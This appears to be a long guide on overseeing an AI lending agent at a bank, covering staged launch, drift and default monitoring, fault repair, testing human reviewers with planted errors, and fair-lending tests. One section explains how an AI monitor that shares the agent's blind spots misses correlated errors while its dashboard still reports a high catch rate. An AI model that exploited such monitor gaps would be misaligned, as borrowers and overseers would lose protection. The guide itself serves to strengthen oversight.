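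Even a representative sample can include too few people from a small group to test the agent well on them. Suppose 1% of applicants earn their income in a foreign currency, so the sample contains about 30 of them. If the agent makes no serious errors on those 30, its error rate for the group could still be up to 9.5%. With 200 such applicants a day, that would mean up to 19 seriously wrong decisions daily. The lender should add several hundred extra cases from small groups and report their results separately. Repeated runs can't replace these extra cases, because running 300 applications ten times each measures how consistent the agent is on those 300 and shows little about other applicants.

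### From old cases to full volume

A staged launch limits the harm from errors that the tests missed. The US guidance doesn't prescribe criteria, so those in the table are illustrative. The lender should write down its own criteria before it sees the results.

| Stage | What the agent does | When the lender moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Historical test | Decides old applications | No serious error in 3,000 representative cases, no unsafe action in the difficult ones, and predictions of default at least as good as the scorecard's |
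| Unseen run | Decides live applications, but only in a log | After a full month, reviewers find it right at least as often as the scorecard where the two disagree |
| Small live share | Decides a random 1% of applications | After 3,000 decisions, serious errors, complaints and referrals are within preset limits, and staff have stopped the agent in a drill |
| Staged expansion | Decides 5%, then 25%, then 98% | The same limits hold at each step, and the first loans are performing no worse than the scorecard's |

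In the historical test, the agent must have only the information that was available when the customer applied. This is harder to ensure for an agent than for a scorecard. If the agent can search the web, it may find that the applicant's employer closed six months after the application. The closure may also be in the language model's training data. Either would make the agent look better at predicting defaults than it is. The most recent applications are least prone to this problem, but few of those borrowers have had time to default.

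During the unseen run, the agent decides the same applications as the scorecard, but nobody handling them sees its decisions. If the two disagree on 3% of 20,000 daily applications, they produce 600 disagreements a day. Reviewers could read a random 50 of these in ten hours, without knowing which system made which decision. The lender has to disconnect the agent from anything that affects customers, because an agent that emails an applicant for a missing payslip is no longer unseen. This stage therefore can't show how customers respond to the agent, or what fraudsters try once they realise they are dealing with one.

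The applications in the small live share must be chosen at random. If branch managers choose them, they may pick easy ones, which would invalidate the comparison with the scorecard. With 1% of applications, the agent makes 200 decisions a day and reaches 3,000 in 15 days. If its serious error rate is 0.1%, the lender can expect one such error every five days, compared with one a day if the agent handles 5% of applications and five a day if it handles 25%.

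The lender should keep the agent at 5% of applications until the first loans are three months old, even though this delays the promised savings. This stage provides the first evidence of whether borrowers the agent chose repay their loans. The lender should also leave 2% of applications with the scorecard permanently, to provide a comparison group and keep the old process working in case the agent fails.

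If the lender changes the agent's model, tools or instructions during the launch, it should repeat the historical test. Otherwise it may expand the use of a system it hasn't tested.

Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before first use, but exceptions are possible for reasons such as an urgent business need, with limits on use or closer monitoring in the meantime. One such limit could be to use the model for only 1% of live applicants. This should not replace the earlier stages, since those applicants have not agreed to take part in a test. The FDIC has asked how examiners can tell controlled experimentation from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

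### Measuring drift

After launch, a lender wants to know whether its applicants still resemble those it tested the system on. Lenders commonly use the *population stability index*, which compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share at some earlier date. If eᵢ is the earlier share in band i and aᵢ is the share now,

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The index is zero if no share has changed. Suppose a scorecard has three bands.

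| Score band | At launch | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06. By a widely used rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means that the population is stable, and one above 0.25 calls for investigation. This lender would therefore see its population marked as stable. But if it automatically approves everyone in the high band, its automatic approvals have risen by half, from 4,000 to 6,000 a day. The index has the same value whether the cause is harmless, such as an advertising campaign that attracted better customers, or applicants have learned which answers earn points.

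The index also doesn't measure repayment. If a recession doubles the default rate in every band while the mix of applicants stays the same, the index is zero. It can also miss a large change in a small group, because that group hardly affects the total. When there are few applicants, the index can suggest a change that hasn't happened. If the lender had only 30 applicants in the period, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.07 on average.

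The lender can address some of this by calculating the index for each input, such as income or time in a job, as well as for the score. It should also track the approval rate directly. An agent may not produce a score, but the lender can still monitor the shares of applications it approves, refuses and refers, how many steps it takes and which tools it uses. If the agent used to consult the credit bureau on 99% of applications and now does so on 91%, someone should find out why, even if the approval rate hasn't changed.

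Average performance figures won't reveal an error that affects one applicant in 5,000. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC wants monitoring to address infrequent events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. To catch such events, the lender needs to search for specific dangerous ones, such as a loan to someone whose application shows no income. It can run these searches every day on every decision.

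### Waiting for loans to go bad

Lenders care most about whether borrowers repay, but they find out late. If the agent approves 4,000 loans a day, the lender will have made 360,000 more by the time the first day's loans are three months old, and many bad loans take longer than that to default.

Lenders track early signs of trouble, such as a missed first payment, and compare loans at the same age. If 1.2% of January's borrowers were behind after three months and 1.8% of June's were, the lender has a warning long before it knows the final losses. The default rate of the whole portfolio is misleading when a lender is growing, because most of the loans are too new to have defaulted. But a missed first payment often results from fraud or a mistake in setting up the payment, so it is less useful for predicting defaults caused by later events, such as a job loss in the second year.

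The 2% of applications left with the scorecard help the lender separate the agent's mistakes from bad luck. If June's loans are worse in both groups, the economy is the likelier cause. If only the agent's loans are worse, the lender should cut the agent's share of applications without waiting for a full explanation. But the comparison group is small. At the same approval rate, it produces about 80 loans a day, or about 2,400 a month. If 1.2% of those were behind on payments, that would be about 29 loans. That number could easily vary by ten by chance, so the lender may need several months of loans to be sure of a modest difference.

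A lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and blocked payments leave a similar gap in fraud data. A system that wrongly refuses good borrowers can therefore look excellent, because the loans it does make perform well. Credit bureau records may show how a refused applicant repaid a loan from another lender. To avoid guessing about the people it turns away, a lender can also approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cutoff and track whether they repay. It will lose money on some of these loans, and it has to consider whether it is fair to lend to people it expects to struggle.

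### Monitoring by other AI systems

A lender can have a second AI system read all 20,000 decisions a day, but that system will catch fewer of the agent's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones.

Suppose the lending agent makes 20 serious errors a day and the monitor catches 90% of errors in its tests. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the causes of the agent's errors, two errors a day get through. If half the agent's errors come from one payslip format that both systems misread, the monitor misses all ten of those and catches nine of the other ten, so 11 get through. The lender's dashboard still shows 90%, because that figure comes from tests in which the testers planted only the kinds of error they had thought of.

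SR 26-2 asks banks to consider how reliance on common data, assumptions or methods could affect several models at once. This concern applies to agents too, although the agencies were writing about conventional models. Buying the monitor from a different vendor helps, though perhaps less than the bank hopes, because language models learn from much of the same text. A monitor that works in another way can be more useful. For example, a plain program could compare the income the agent used with the salary payments into the applicant's account, which would catch the payslip error without reading a payslip.

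The lender should test the monitor on the agent's actual errors, including those discovered only through customer complaints. It should also count false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of decisions, staff receive 200 false alarms a day along with the 9 or 18 real errors, and they may soon start closing alerts without reading them.

People still need to read some decisions that the monitor passed. Reading 50 random decisions a day would almost immediately reveal a fault that affects one decision in 20, but at an error rate of 0.1% it would find only one error every 20 days on average. It is better to take half of the sample from cases where a shared mistake is most likely, such as those with new document formats or unusual kinds of income.

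### Internal audit

SR 26-2 gives internal auditors a narrower job than validators. Auditors generally assess whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, rather than repeating the validation. For a staged launch, an auditor could check whether the lender wrote its criteria before it saw the results, and whether anyone relaxed them later. The auditor could also ask when a validator last delayed a launch. If none has in five years, the validators may lack the standing to do so, though it's also possible that the developers are exceptionally good.

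*Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports that risk managers have warned that the United States is substituting internal auditors for supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. The concern is reasonable because auditors are employees of the bank, may hope for another job there, and will find it awkward to criticise a control they helped to design. An auditor arguing with the head of lending also has a weaker case if banks are not criticised for failing to follow guidance. The board's audit committee can partly compensate by hearing from the auditor without executives in the room.

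### Repair after a fault

Suppose the lender discovers on 24 March that its agent has been treating the weekly pay on one payroll company's payslips as monthly pay, and refusing people who could afford their loans. The lender should stop the agent from deciding applications with these payslips, then find out when the fault began, which was almost certainly before the first complaint on 12 March. The lender might find in its logs that the vendor updated its model on 3 March, and it can test whether the update caused the fault by running applications from before and after it.

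*Finding everyone affected* means going through all the decisions since 3 March, about 440,000 in 22 days. The lender can search the stored documents for the payslip format and rerun those applications through the corrected agent. An agent's answers vary, so a single run may miss people near the threshold. Those cases need several runs or review by a person. The search should also include people who received a smaller loan or a higher interest rate, and those who gave up when the agent asked for yet another document, because a list of refusals would omit them. If the lender deleted the documents after each decision, it may have to write to everyone who applied.

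*Correcting* the decision requires the lender to make the offer it would have made in March, not just apologize and invite the customer to reapply. The lender should also remove the refusal from any internal record that other systems use, or its marketing software may go on excluding these customers for years. It should keep the faulty decisions out of the data for its next model, which might otherwise learn to treat people with this employer as poor risks.

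*Compensation* depends on what each person did next. Someone who borrowed $5,000 elsewhere for a year at 24% instead of 12%, repaying monthly, paid about $340 more in interest, which is easy to calculate once the customer supplies the other loan agreement. The loss is harder to estimate for someone who couldn't repair a van and missed three weeks' work. A flat payment to everyone, with a larger one for people who can show a larger loss, compensates customers quickly. It will overpay some of them, but that usually costs less than investigating every case.

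People who did not carry out the repair then have to verify it. They should sample mainly from customers classified as unaffected, because checking those who received payments can't find anyone the search missed. If they read 300 of 430,000 supposedly unaffected cases and find no mistakes, the calculation used for clean trials shows that up to 1%, or 4,300 people, could still be wrongly classified, at 95% confidence. A larger sample of the cases where mistakes are most likely, such as other payslips that show weekly pay, would be more informative than another 300 random cases.

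## Human review that changes outcomes

Staff who verify a repair know which fault they are looking for, but reviewers of live decisions are often told only to "provide oversight", so nobody can tell whether they do it well. A bank should write down which errors it wants a review to stop, how soon, and how it will find out whether the review stops them. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in a letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, that a bank should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls.

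The lender that receives 20,000 applications a day can test whether its reviewers meet a target, such as correcting at least half of its agent's errors before customers hear the outcome.

### Planting errors

Suppose the agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong, counting both small and serious mistakes, which comes to 400 errors a day. Over a few weeks, the lender slips 50 cases with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, and they catch 20. If they review every decision, catch real errors at the same rate, and add none of their own, they correct 160 of the 400 daily errors and leave about 240.

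The reviewers seem to miss the target, though 50 cases are too few to be sure. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, which would leave between 185 and 290 errors uncaught. The result also depends on which errors the lender plants. Obvious errors inflate the catch rate, so it is better to reuse mistakes revealed by customers' complaints. The lender must also make sure that no planted decision takes effect.

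Reviewers can also spoil decisions that were right. If N is the number of decisions, E the number of errors among them, c the share of errors that reviewers correct and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change, then

errors after review = E(1 − c) + (N − E)f

With f at 1%, the reviewers wrongly reverse 196 of the 19,600 correct decisions. The lender ends up with 436 errors, more than it would have had without review. At this catch rate, review reduces errors only if f is below about 0.8%.

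The override rate can't show any of this, because these reviewers and the other two teams in the table each changed 356 decisions, or 1.8% of the total.

| Team | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good reviewers | 350 | 6 | 56 |
| The reviewers in the test | 160 | 196 | 436 |
| Reviewers who override at random | 7 | 349 | 742 |

To tell the teams apart, the lender can have a second reviewer judge a sample of overrides without knowing which answer came from the agent. If all errors cost the same, the review helps only when more than half of the overrides are improvements. Errors rarely cost the same, so the lender should also weigh them by cost. Preventing one $50,000 bad loan may make up for several mistaken refusals financially, but it doesn't justify them to the people refused.

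### Five designs and what they cost

The table compares five ways of using reviewers on the same 20,000 decisions. We assume that a review takes 12 minutes, and that reviewers correct 40% of the errors they see and never turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The numbers of referrals and complaints are illustrative.

| Design | Cases reviewed a day | Staff hours a day | Errors corrected a day |
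|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | 20,000 | 4,000 | 160, before they take effect |
| Referral of doubtful or large cases | 1,000, containing 200 errors | 200 | 80, before they take effect |
| Random sampling afterwards | 200, containing 4 errors | 40 | 1 or 2, afterwards |
| Review on complaint | 100, containing 30 errors | 20 | 12, afterwards |
| Supervision of the whole system | None individually | 48, for two people around the clock | None individually, but they can stop a fault that affects many customers |

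Having reviewers approve every case takes 25 staff hours per error corrected, while referring only selected cases to them takes 2.5. Referral is more efficient only because errors are ten times as common in the referred cases as in cases overall, so the advantage disappears if the lender selects those cases badly.

A lender can refer cases to human reviewers by uncertainty, choosing those where the system's decision is least certain, such as scores near the cutoff, or by value, choosing large loans. It can also combine the two by multiplying the chance of an error by its cost. If an error would lose the whole amount, a $2,000 decision with a 40% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $800, while a $50,000 decision with a 5% chance has an expected loss of $2,500. A reviewer with time for only one of these should take the large loan, even though that decision is much less likely to be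 wrong.

Random sampling corrects almost no errors, but of the designs in the table that can estimate the error rate among cases nobody doubted, it takes the least staff time. Having a person approve every case could also provide an estimate, but it would take 4,000 staff hours a day instead of 40. Sampling needs better reviewers than the other designs do to produce a good estimate. If the true error rate is 2%, reviewers who notice 40% of errors would report 0.8%, and the lender might raise the agent's limits as a result. Having two people read 50 cases slowly is more useful than having one person skim 200.

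Reviewing complaints takes little effort because customers identify the cases themselves. However, customers don't complain about loans they should not have received, and many who are wrongly refused assume the bank was right. A legal right to human review, where one exists, doesn't change this much, since the customer still has to ask for it.

Most lenders with high volumes will want to refer cases to human reviewers where they can predict the system will make errors, have reviewers check a small random sample of other decisions for errors they can't predict, and keep someone on duty who can stop the system.

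### Learning to defer

A system's uncertainty about a case doesn't guarantee that a person will do better. *Learning to defer* addresses this. An algorithm estimates how likely the system and each reviewer are to get a particular case wrong, then assigns the case to the system or to a person within a fixed workload. If eᵢⱼ is the chance that decision-maker j gets case i wrong and cᵢ is the cost of an error on that case, the algorithm looks for the assignment that minimises

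Σ cᵢ eᵢⱼ

over all cases, while giving each reviewer j no more than Hⱼ cases.

Suppose an analyst has time to review only one of two suspicious payments of equal value. On the first, the system has a 30% chance of error and the analyst 28%. On the second, the system has a 15% chance of error and the analyst 3%, because the analyst can phone the customer. Referral by uncertainty sends the analyst the first payment, because the system is more likely to misjudge it, and this reduces the risk of error by two percentage points, whereas learning to defer sends the second, because the analyst improves more on the system there, and reduces the risk by twelve.

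The analyst's chance of error is hard to estimate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that standard methods need a human decision on every case in the training data. Fraud analysts might review only the hardest 5% of purchases, so their record is weak evidence of how they would handle the rest. The paper also notes that simply passing low-confidence cases to people already improves performance substantially, so any more elaborate method has a fairly strong baseline to beat.

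Researchers have built test data to get around the shortage. In *FiFAR* (2023), Alves and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and elsewhere created a dataset of bank account fraud that includes the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts with different biases and sources of information. They used it to compare ways of assigning cases in 300 scenarios with limits on the analysts' capacity. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a set-up closer to a bank's routine, in which one model raises alerts and people review only those. Its six scenarios vary how readily the model raises an alert and how much each kind of error costs.

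Experiments like these can show that one assignment method beats another when analysts behave as assumed. They are weak evidence about real staff, because simulated analysts don't face pressures such as a manager who dislikes blocked payments. Even basic public information about fraud review is hard to find. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, found no public source for how long a typical review takes, so it assumes six minutes. It also assumes that analysts stop 85% of the fraudulent payments they review when a thief has taken over the account, but only 55% when a fraudster has talked the customer into paying. All its staffing results depend on assumptions like these.

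A bank can measure how its reviewers perform by timing them and planting errors of each type. If it also sends them a small random share of ordinary cases, it will learn how they do on cases that are easy for the system. Until it has that data, referring cases by uncertainty and value is probably good enough.

### When lending staff improve on a model

The best-known field experiment on this question involved companies that sell goods on credit. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a platform whose machine-learning model gives these lenders a credit score and a recommended credit line for each customer. In December 2018, a random half of 428 lenders got a slider that let them adjust the recommendation to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half still saw only the model's figures.

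Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider than in the control group. The benefit came mainly from customers that were private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms on social media.

It made payment performance worse among customers with many suppliers competing for them. Orders rose by 68% more than in the control group, so lenders may have accepted that risk to win business. The 68% figure calls for some caution because the order data came partly from customers' own projections and couldn't be broken down by type of customer. Still, an override that the risk department sees as an error may be a deliberate choice by sales.

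Lenders without the slider could already depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. It covers only two months of trade credit, which is shorter and simpler than a bank loan. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a later field experiment with loan evaluators by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of well-chosen overrides, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind each recommendation didn't override much more often than the others, but they chose better because they could spot cases where the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. Collaboration between the evaluators and the algorithm reduced wrongful refusals without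 significantly increasing bad loans.

The lenders in the first experiment may have known things the model did not, whereas Lu's evaluators could improve decisions by reading the model's reasons critically. Two other studies suggest that extra information matters. *Second Opinions* studies the online lender LendingClub, which picked some borrowers at random for staff to verify. The staff's changes to interest rates predicted defaults beyond what the algorithm had predicted. UCLA Anderson Review reports on research comparing local loan officers with remote ones. Local officers refused 11.5% of refinancing applications and remote officers 16.5%, yet default rates were similar or slightly lower for loans handled locally. That study compares people with other people, but a remote officer working from the file is in much the same position as a reviewer who sees only the system's inputs.

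*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which many banks send to people. The experiment compared the two as alternatives, so it doesn't rule out that people could improve a complex decision by adding to the algorithm's information. But it suggests that complexity is a poor reason to refer a loan unless the reviewer can find out something new.

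The results may also depend on the period studied. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) used data on millions of US car loans to compare automated with manual underwriting before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Defaults on automated loans rose relative to manual ones, most of all among high-risk borrowers. The models were trained on data from before the lockdowns, while human underwriters could ask about a borrower's current situation, such as whether the restaurant where a waiter worked was still open. Fully automated lenders also suffered more than those that used both methods. Human review of risky loans may therefore be useful in a crisis, even if those are the loans people judge worst in ordinary years.

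### Thirty minutes and a Friday afternoon

The most detailed evidence on what makes reviewers useful comes from a Chinese lender to small businesses. Its model recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024 and estimates what each would have earned on the model's terms.

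Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the officers added to profits on average, but in their detailed results the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, less than the estimated 13,377 yuan on the model's terms. Officers did better on 52% of loans, but a few large losses outweighed those gains. The comparison leaves out applicants whom officers refused, so it could understate the officers' value if they were good at spotting bad borrowers. It also assumes that borrowers would have behaved the same way on different terms.

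The variation between loans is more informative than the average. Measured as a share of the amount lent, the officers' contribution was 0.5 percentage points higher when they had written long comments, and almost 0.9 points higher when they had noted that the borrower's family would help to repay. It was about one point lower when officer and borrower came from the same town, which suggests favouritism, and 0.6 points lower for loans approved in the last working hour of a Friday. These are correlations, but they fit what one would expect of loan officers.

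Of the things reviewers need, *time* is the easiest to calculate and the first that a bank cuts. The officers in this study each approved an average of 792 loans in 2024, about three per working day, and refused others. An officer with 72 seconds per case doesn't have time to hold an interview.

A reviewer can get information the system did not use from an interview, a phone call or a visit. A reviewer who sees only the documents the system used can still check its reasons, as Lu's evaluators did, so the screen should show those reasons. Where automation bias is a concern, the bank could ask the reviewer to record a provisional view before seeing the recommendation. This takes longer, so it may suit large loans better than small ones.

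*Authority to depart from the system* has to include the power to change the outcome directly. If reviewers can reverse a refusal only by writing to a committee that meets weekly, most will soon stop trying. This authority also needs limits. Lu recommends setting rules for when staff may override a recommendation and regularly reviewing how overrides affect each kind of error. A short list of acceptable grounds, such as "the income figure is wrong" or "the applicant has supplied new evidence", would let a reviewer act immediately and make later checks easier.

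*No penalty for disagreeing* is harder to arrange than it sounds. The Chinese lender displayed each officer's approval count on a large screen in its meeting room, and officers who lagged behind their colleagues made less profitable decisions. In July 2024 it began to include loan quality explicitly in officers' evaluations. Their interviews then added more value, and personal ties and targets did less harm. However, tiredness and distrust of the model did more harm, perhaps because officers with more at stake were more inclined to trust themselves.

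A bank should hold reviewers accountable for the overall quality of their decisions rather than for each override that turns out badly. A reviewer who reverses 20 refusals and sees two of the borrowers default may have done excellent work. The bank should check for missed errors as often as it checks for mistaken overrides, and it can do so fairly by planting the same errors in every reviewer's cases.

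### Sound Practice 10 and checks along the way

The tenth of the Financial Stability Board's twelve voluntary sound practices concerns human oversight. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version of October 2026 calls on firms to maintain effective human supervision in proportion to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each use.

In its June draft, the Board said that effective oversight should improve decisions, prevent harm or provide redress, and that the people involved need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggested rewarding reviewers for the quality of their oversight, studying patterns in their overrides, and assigning monitoring to staff who had not helped build the system. It also listed six common forms of oversight: human in the loop; human on the loop; the kill switch; AI in the loop, in which software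 alerts the people who monitor a system; human in command, in which people set the system's autonomy and limits; and contestability, which gives customers a way to appeal.

These options are helpful, but they address different problems. A kill switch does nothing for a single applicant whose income the agent misread, and an appeal comes too late once a payment has reached a thief. The draft also told firms to assess whether their overseers were effective, but it did not set a test or a minimum standard. One way to follow that advice would be to plant errors and check whether the overseers catch them.

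The Board's position on agents seems to have shifted a little. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interpreted the draft as favouring human in command for agents, because reviewing decisions one by one does not scale. The final text's triggers for human approval put more weight on individual decisions. The two approaches can be combined if people set the limits for most of an agent's work and approve only the actions that meet a trigger.

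Two officials at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, have called for human oversight of banks' AI. In May 2026 its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, said that people should check the results of AI credit assessments at numerous points along a chain of AI processes, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Merkeviciute's colleague Alain Otaegui accepted a high degree of automation in fraud detection and identity checks, but said that banks needed "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". Both were speaking in interviews, and their remarks don't set a rule for how many checks a bank needs.

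It makes sense to check an agent's work at several points because a reviewer at the end may see only a tidy summary. Suppose a lending agent reads the documents, establishes the applicant's income, calculates what they can afford and drafts an offer. If it mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay, the affordability calculation and the offer will both be based on the wrong income. A reviewer who reads only the offer may miss the error, but one who compares the income with the payslip can find it in three minutes.

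Four checks of three minutes each take as much staff time as one 12-minute review, but they make the application wait four times. If each wait lasts an hour, the applicant waits half a working day. A bank should put its checks where an error would be hard to see later or where the next action is hard to undo, and let the agent do the rest of the work without stopping.

### The objection that review is slow and expensive

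Pan warns that applying human approval too broadly can undermine the efficiency that automation is meant to create. The designs in the earlier table support this. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, having reviewers approve every case costs the lender $160,000 a day, or $1,000 for each error corrected. Referral costs $8,000 a day, or $100 for each error corrected. If an average error does $400 of harm, referral saves more than it costs, while universal approval loses money even before counting the decisions that reviewers make worse.

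The delay also falls mostly on people who did nothing wrong. Of the 1,000 applicants whose cases the lender refers each day, 800 would have received the right decision immediately. An hour's wait matters far more for a payment at a shop's till than for a car loan. Where the delay would do more harm than the errors that review would prevent, the bank should let the decision take effect at once and spend the money on finding and reversing mistakes quickly.

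These are good reasons to remove some checkpoints, but a bank should first test each one with planted errors. If reviewers catch few of them, the bank may be able to fix the review by giving reviewers more time or better information. If they catch nearly all of them but hardly ever find a real error, the system may have become good enough to need less review. Pan acknowledges that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability when interventions are rare. The bank should then record that purpose and not count the checkpoint as protection against errors.

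Reviewers are also expensive to replace. The Chinese lender dispensed with loan officers in 2021 and used its model for every lending decision. By mid-2023 a regulatory cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and competition was pushing the company towards small businesses that its data described poorly. It decided it needed human judgement again and had to recruit experienced officers from other financial institutions. A bank that keeps even a small team deciding real cases would already have experienced reviewers if it needed to expand human review.

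## Automated lending decisions

Loan officers at an automated lender see only the applications that the software sends them, and a few settings determine which ones it sends. One setting might refuse anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year, and another might set the estimated default risk above which the software refuses an application. An employee can change either setting in a minute and affect thousands of applicants, so these settings need at least as much control as the model that estimates the risk.

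### From application to offer

Suppose a nurse asks a British online lender for £7,000 to buy a car. The software compares the nurse's name, address and identity document with outside records, then fetches a credit file and, with the nurse's permission, recent bank transactions. A mismatch can end the application before the lender has considered whether the nurse can repay. People who have recently moved or changed their name are particularly at risk, and a lender whose statistics include only applicants who received a score will not count those whose applications end this way.

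A model then estimates the probability that the nurse will default, say 6%. The software next applies policy rules, which are limits the lender enforces regardless of that estimate, such as a ban on loans that would take debt repayments above 40% of income. It then sets the interest rate, mainly from the estimated risk and the lender's own borrowing costs. Finally, it approves, refuses or refers the application. The order varies between lenders. Some apply the simplest rules first, such as age limits, to avoid paying for the credit files of applicants they would refuse anyway.

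| Step | What can go wrong | Control | Who may change the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and data | A real person fails, or the file belongs to someone else | Staff check a sample of failures every week | Operations, once fraud and compliance staff agree |
| Score | The model misjudges risk | Validation, then monitoring for drift | Developers, once validators approve |
| Policy rules | A rule refuses people whom nobody meant to exclude | A list of rules, with an owner and a monthly count of refusals for each | Credit policy committee |
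| Price | The rate breaks a legal cap, or similar customers pay different rates | Run-time check on the lowest and highest rate | Pricing committee, once risk staff approve |
| Approve, refuse or refer | Someone moves the cut-off to meet a sales target | Daily cap on lending and a record of every change | Head of lending within a narrow range, risk committee beyond it |

Policy rules probably get the least scrutiny, because US model-risk guidance mostly doesn't cover them, although a single rule can lead to more refusals than the model does. A useful monthly figure for each rule is the number of applicants refused only because of that rule. If a rule about time at an address excludes 900 applicants a month this way, the lender should have evidence that they would repay less reliably than its customers.

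### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose a loan like the nurse's earns the lender £800 if the customer repays and loses £6,000 if the customer defaults. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit is

(1 − p) × £800 − p × £6,000 = £800 − £6,800p

The expected profit is positive as long as the probability of default, p, is below 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. The nurse's loan, at 6%, has an expected profit of £392. If the lender charged enough to earn £1,100 on a repaid loan, the cut-off would rise to 1,100/7,100, or 15.5%, assuming the higher repayments didn't cause more defaults. A pricing team can therefore change who gets a loan, especially if the software recalculates the cut-off automatically.

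The lender might refer applicants with an estimated risk between 9% and 14% to a person. The expected profit is only £188 at 9%, and the expected loss is £152 at 14%, so modest new information could reverse the decision. Suppose that half the applicants with an estimated risk of 12% have an actual risk of 6%, and the other half 18%. The software would refuse them all. A reviewer who could tell them apart would approve the lower-risk half, at an average profit of £392 each, or £196 for every case reviewed. Each review would cost £8 if it took twelve minutes at £40 an hour.

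The same review would be wasted on applicants at 3%, because the lender would want to lend to all of them even if half really had a 1% risk and half 5%. Real reviewers won't separate good and bad risks as accurately as in this example, and those who only reread the file may not separate them at all, but the example's conclusion would hold even if reviewers were much less accurate.

The next table shows what different cut-offs would do at an invented lender with 10,000 applicants a month. The model puts the risk below 9% for 6,500 of them, with an average of about 4.5%. Another 1,000 fall between 9% and 11.8%, averaging 10.4%, and 700 between 11.8% and 14%, averaging 12.9%. For simplicity, the software decides every case.

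| Cut-off | Loans | Expected defaults | Default rate | Expected profit | Profit if defaults rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6,500 | 295 | 4.5% | £3.19m | £2.19m |
| 11.8% | 7,500 | 399 | 5.3% | £3.29m | £1.93m |
| 14% | 8,200 | 489 | 6.0% | £3.23m | £1.57m |

In an ordinary year, the lender earns almost the same profit at all three cut-offs. The cut-offs differ much more in how many people get a loan and in how the lender fares in a downturn. Lowering the cut-off from 14% to 9% reduces the number of loans by a fifth and the number of defaults by two fifths, and in a bad year it would leave the lender £620,000 better off each month.

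The average default rate can mislead a committee. With a cut-off of 14%, the average is 6.0%, well below the break-even point of 11.8%, but the 700 riskiest loans lose an average of £77 each. Anyone who proposes a new cut-off should have to show the expected result for the loans it would add, separately from the rest.

### Testing for discrimination

A new cut-off may also affect some groups of applicants more than others. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Lawyers call it *disparate treatment* when a lender treats people differently for one of these reasons. *Disparate impact* means that a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another, and either lacks a good enough business reason or could be replaced by a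 less harmful one.

Removing race and sex from the data doesn't rule out disparate treatment, because another variable can act as a proxy. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a report by a law firm that spent three years examining the model, describes a close proxy as a variable that predicts default solely or largely because it correlates with a protected trait. The length of someone's credit history, for example, is closely related to their age. It also gives some information about how they handle debt, so lenders often keep it but treat all values above, say, 120 months alike.

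Testers look for disparate impact by comparing outcomes between groups. US lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so testers usually estimate it, typically from surnames and addresses. The usual measure for approvals is the *adverse impact ratio*, the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If a model approves 45% of the protected group and 60% of the comparison group, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75.

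The lender then looks for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that narrows the gap and still serves the lender's purpose. Suppose it finds one that approves 58% of group A and 50% of group B, for a ratio of 0.86. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the new model approves 500 more people from group B and 200 fewer from group A. If the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 5.0% to 5.2%, the expected profit on the loans described above falls from £4.83 million to £4.82 million, so the lender could hardly claim that it needed the first model.

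By a common rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The rule comes from US guidance on hiring and has several weaknesses in lending:

- It ignores chance. Approving 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 9 of 20 from another gives 0.75, but a difference of three people could easily be luck. With 100,000 applicants in each group, even 0.95 may be far too large a gap to be luck.
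- It depends on which outcome the tester counts. Approval rates of 98% and 92% give a reassuring 0.94, although the second group's refusal rate is four times as high.
- A lender can improve the ratio without helping anyone. If it cut group A's approval rate from 60% to 54% and left group B at 45%, the ratio would rise to 0.83.
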